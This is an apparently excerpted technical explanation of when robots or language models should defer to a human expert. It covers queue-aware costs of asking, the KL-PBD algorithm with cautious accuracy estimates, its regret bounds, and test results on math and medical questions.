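Suppose several delivery robots share an operator who has a 50% chance of finishing a query at each step, and that each waiting query costs 0.1 per step. If no more queries will arrive, a new one behind b others waits for an average of (b + 1)/0.5 − 1 further steps. The price and thresholds are then:

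| Queries already waiting | Price of asking | Threshold, perfect operator | Threshold, operator errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

With ten queries waiting, a robot in the courtyard should proceed alone even if the operator is perfect. If more queries may arrive, asking is even harder to justify, because later queries would have to wait behind the new one. A fixed threshold of 0.11 is right only when the queue is empty. Measures that count interventions, such as the return on human effort, also leave out this waiting. Long takeovers like those LazyDAgger encourages would lengthen the wait by keeping the operator from the other robots.

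The system also has to learn how accurate each confidence level is, and it finds out whether an answer was right only after an expert has reviewed it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, repeats these steps:

1. For each confidence level, record how many reviewed answers were right.
2. Calculate a cautious estimate of the accuracy, the lowest value still reasonably consistent with those reviews.
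3. Use the cautious estimates to calculate the price of asking with the current queue.
4. Ask if the expected penalty for a wrong answer, at the cautious estimate, exceeds that price.

In a run of 100,000 questions, the cautious estimate is about 0.34 if 18 of the first 20 reviewed answers are right, and about 0.86 if 1,800 of the first 2,000 are. Without this caution, a few lucky early answers could raise the estimate enough to stop the queries that would correct it.

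The guarantee limits *regret*, the expected extra cost compared with the best rule chosen with every accuracy known in advance. For K confidence levels and T questions, regret grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average extra cost per question approaches zero. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. The guarantee does not ensure that the confidence levels are informative, because the best rule uses the same levels.

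Tests of the algorithm used mathematical and medical questions, with stored correct answers in place of human experts. Confidence was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On the medical questions, it predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the confidence scores as true probabilities of being correct had 20 to 65 times the regret of an improved version of KL-PBD. On the mathematical questions, where confidence was more informative, such a rule was competitive with the original KL-PBD.

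Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered every question before the next one arrived. When experts were slower, both versions of KL-PBD generally did much better than rules that ignored the queue.
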